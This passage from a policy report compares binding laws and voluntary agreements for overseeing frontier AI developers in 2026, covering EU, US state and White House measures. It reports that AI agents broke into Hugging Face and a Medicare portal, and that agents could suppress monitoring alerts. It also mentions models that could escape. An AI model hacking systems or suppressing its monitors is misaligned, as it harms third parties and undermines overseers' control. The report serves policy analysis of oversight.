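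So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, found the office very cooperative before its powers took effect and more demanding afterwards. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

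The incidents of summer 2026 led the Commission to ask OpenAI and Anthropic harder questions. It considered what they had told it voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

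Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had answered the earlier request and reported incidents as the Act requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A legal duty to report can't produce information a company doesn't have, and a lack of information was also part of the problem with the Medicare break-in.

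It is also unclear how early the Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could act after such an escape but couldn't regulate the test that led to it.

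By early December, as far as the public record shows, the Commission had not used the Act's strongest powers, which include fines, recalls and compulsory evaluations of models. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible.

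A law like this also gives a government little power over a company that doesn't sell in the country, or that would rather give up its customers there than comply. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organizations, so a British version of the EU Act would probably not have given UK AISI access to the model in September 2026.

### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they find and reduce severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

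Within weeks, a watchdog group made the first public accusation. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without keeping to its own safety commitments, Fortune (2026) reported that February. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. No public penalty seems to have followed.

The case shows that under SB 53, unlike under a voluntary promise, a company that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law. But violations have to be detected, and the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check whether a developer follows its framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defended California's approach of trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims, but concluded that the state needs stronger outside assessment and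 better information on serious incidents. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California government.

Illinois tries to fill this gap with audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 2028 large developers will need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The auditor must have suitable expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to a state agency and the attorney general.

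California's SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, included annual outside audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement that was later removed during months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". A government that wants to replace an MoU with a law has to overcome any opposition from the companies that signed the MoU, and it may end up with a weaker law than it proposed.

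New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the strictest deadline for reporting incidents. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

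The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The developer can correct its report later. These two rules would remove OpenAI's excuse for its four-week delay in Australia. Large developers must also keep unredacted copies of what they publish for five years, so an investigator could later read the redacted parts.

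The RAISE Act would probably not have helped with the Medicare break-in. An agent reading some program files may not meet the legal conditions for a critical safety incident, and the report would go to New York rather than Canberra. California's 15-day reporting rule has similar limits. But if it had applied from 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did.

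New York's law also requires developers to make assessment payments, which presumably help to fund the new oversight office, much as banks pay for their own supervision. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is more than five times CAISI's regular annual budget.

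### Are the fines large enough?

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue.

A company that thinks only about money gains from breaking a rule if

money saved > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

Suppose the company can launch a product a week earlier by skipping a safeguard it promised in its framework, and the product brings in a tenth of the company's revenue. The extra week is worth about $38 million. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. A $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 6%.

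Small fines may still be enough to get companies to file incident reports, which cost little to file. A public finding that a company broke a safety law could also hurt it more than the fine, especially if it sells to banks and governments.

### When a company gives incomplete answers

California has gone furthest in using legal powers to demand information from a developer. At the end of September 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

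Less than seven weeks later, Bonta sued. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Bonta's office also said it doesn't know the problem's full extent because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

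If the allegations are true, a subpoena doesn't guarantee useful answers any more than an MoU does, but a government enforcing the law can then ask a court to intervene. California has asked a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general has asked for a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). No minister could get either order by invoking an MoU. But California may wait years for a judgment.

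CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the lawsuit rests at least partly on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. Bonta argues, among other things, that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, a company's voluntary public promises could have legal consequences. That might eventually apply to what developers announce about government testing, even where the MoU itself has no legal force.

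### The White House accord

The Trump administration prefers what the president calls "self-policing". On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

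This structure is sensible and addresses a weakness in how developers monitor and restrain their models. METR has testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. An outside auditor could check whether a model can get around the monitoring.

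The accord gives the government no access to models or audit reports, and nobody can enforce it. The companies choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in financial auditing, but financial auditors have professional rules and a regulator. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, called the accord's weakness a "giant loophole" in a headline in *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026). Illinois law at least requires auditors to be independent and developers to publish a version of the audit.

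After signing the accord, the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. Outsiders could check fairly easily whether the companies meet these deadlines, which is an improvement on most MoUs. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so the accord has not yet produced a known audit.

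Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, is studying how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies and is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several developers for possibly unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony from executives.

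### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its commitment.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies could solve problems that neither the MoUs nor the state laws deal with well. A government tester usually sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks. An evaluator inside the company could follow a model through training and watch how staff use it before release, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. The evaluator might also notice when the company decides not to send a model to a government.

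If a company can choose its evaluators, end their contracts and approve what they publish, the evaluators are closer to consultants than to inspectors. To be useful to the public, they would need the right to report serious findings to a government without the company's permission. Bank supervisors who work inside a bank have that right because they answer to the state.

### Making employers report job losses

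Governments can require economic data from employers as well as from AI companies. In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Under the bill, large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled.

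A legal duty to report layoffs made because of AI would cover what the Anthropic Economic Index leaves out, but the reason for a layoff can be hard to pin down. An employer that cuts 200 jobs after a bad year and buys an AI system the same month can honestly give either reason, and may prefer whichever sounds better to investors or staff. In 2025, New York added a box about automation to the layoff notices that larger employers must file, and Bloomberg reported a few months later that no employer had ticked it. This is probably because requiring employers to explain their motives produces poor data, though it's possible that automation caused none of those layoffs.

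Laws on official statistics avoid the problem by requiring businesses to report facts. Under Britain's Statistics of Trade Act 1947, a business that receives a compulsory official survey must answer it or face a fine. American law similarly requires businesses to answer the economic census. A business can count its employees by age and occupation, and report which AI products it pays for, without having to decide what caused what. Researchers can then look for the effect themselves.

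Governments have made little use of this power for AI. The main British and American surveys that ask firms about AI use are voluntary. Britain could also go directly to the AI companies, since the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets its statistics authority require larger businesses to hand over data they already hold. The authority isn't known to have done this with an AI developer, and it might struggle to enforce a demand for records held in California. But ministers could ask for totals and enterprise accounts from a stronger position if the companies knew the government could use the law to get them.

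### Which arguments have evidence behind them?

Supporters of binding rules say that law reaches companies that don't want to cooperate. The Commission provided some evidence for this when it got answers from OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary information insufficient. No law is yet known to have forced a developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing. The US government's export-control directive against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that law can take a model off the market, but not that it can give scientists enough time with one.

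They also say that law survives a change of political mood, and the evidence for this from 2026 is fairly good. Without a vote in Congress, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. SB 53 stayed in force all year, although the federal government was trying to limit state AI laws. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that President Trump's December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force on AI litigation. A White House proposal would also override state AI laws, but it had not become law by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

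Laws aren't permanent either. If Congress adopted that proposal, the state laws could lose their force. Companies can also challenge them in court, as xAI has done by suing to overturn a California law on disclosing training data and to block Colorado's AI law (Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*). MoUs don't face such lawsuits, since a company that dislikes one doesn't sign it.

The main argument for voluntary terms is that they adapt faster, and the dates support it. The accord's signatories promised to have auditors about three months after signing, while Illinois's audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. However, this comparison overstates the accord's advantage, because hiring an auditor is much easier than completing an audit that someone can check.

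The argument is also weaker against these laws than against detailed technical rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The state laws leave developers to write their own frameworks. Under the RAISE Act, a company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This keeps the law flexible, but a company could also use that flexibility to weaken its promises.

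The last argument is that companies cooperate more deeply when nobody forces them. Voluntary testing has been thorough, and the access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in 2025 led them to fix faults. A company that fears a fine might send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers, and California's complaint about redacted messages is consistent with that concern.

But nobody has shown that legal duties prevent this kind of cooperation. OpenAI was subject to SB 53 and under investigation in California when it gave UK AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI can't fine OpenAI, though, and a company may be less open with testers who can. A government could reduce that risk by keeping its testers separate from its enforcers, and by using the law to set minimum requirements, such as early access and prompt incident reports, and an MoU to cover the deeper technical work. The first real comparison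 will probably come from the EU, if the AI Office uses its power to evaluate a model and publishes enough to show outsiders whether it found as much as the British testers do.
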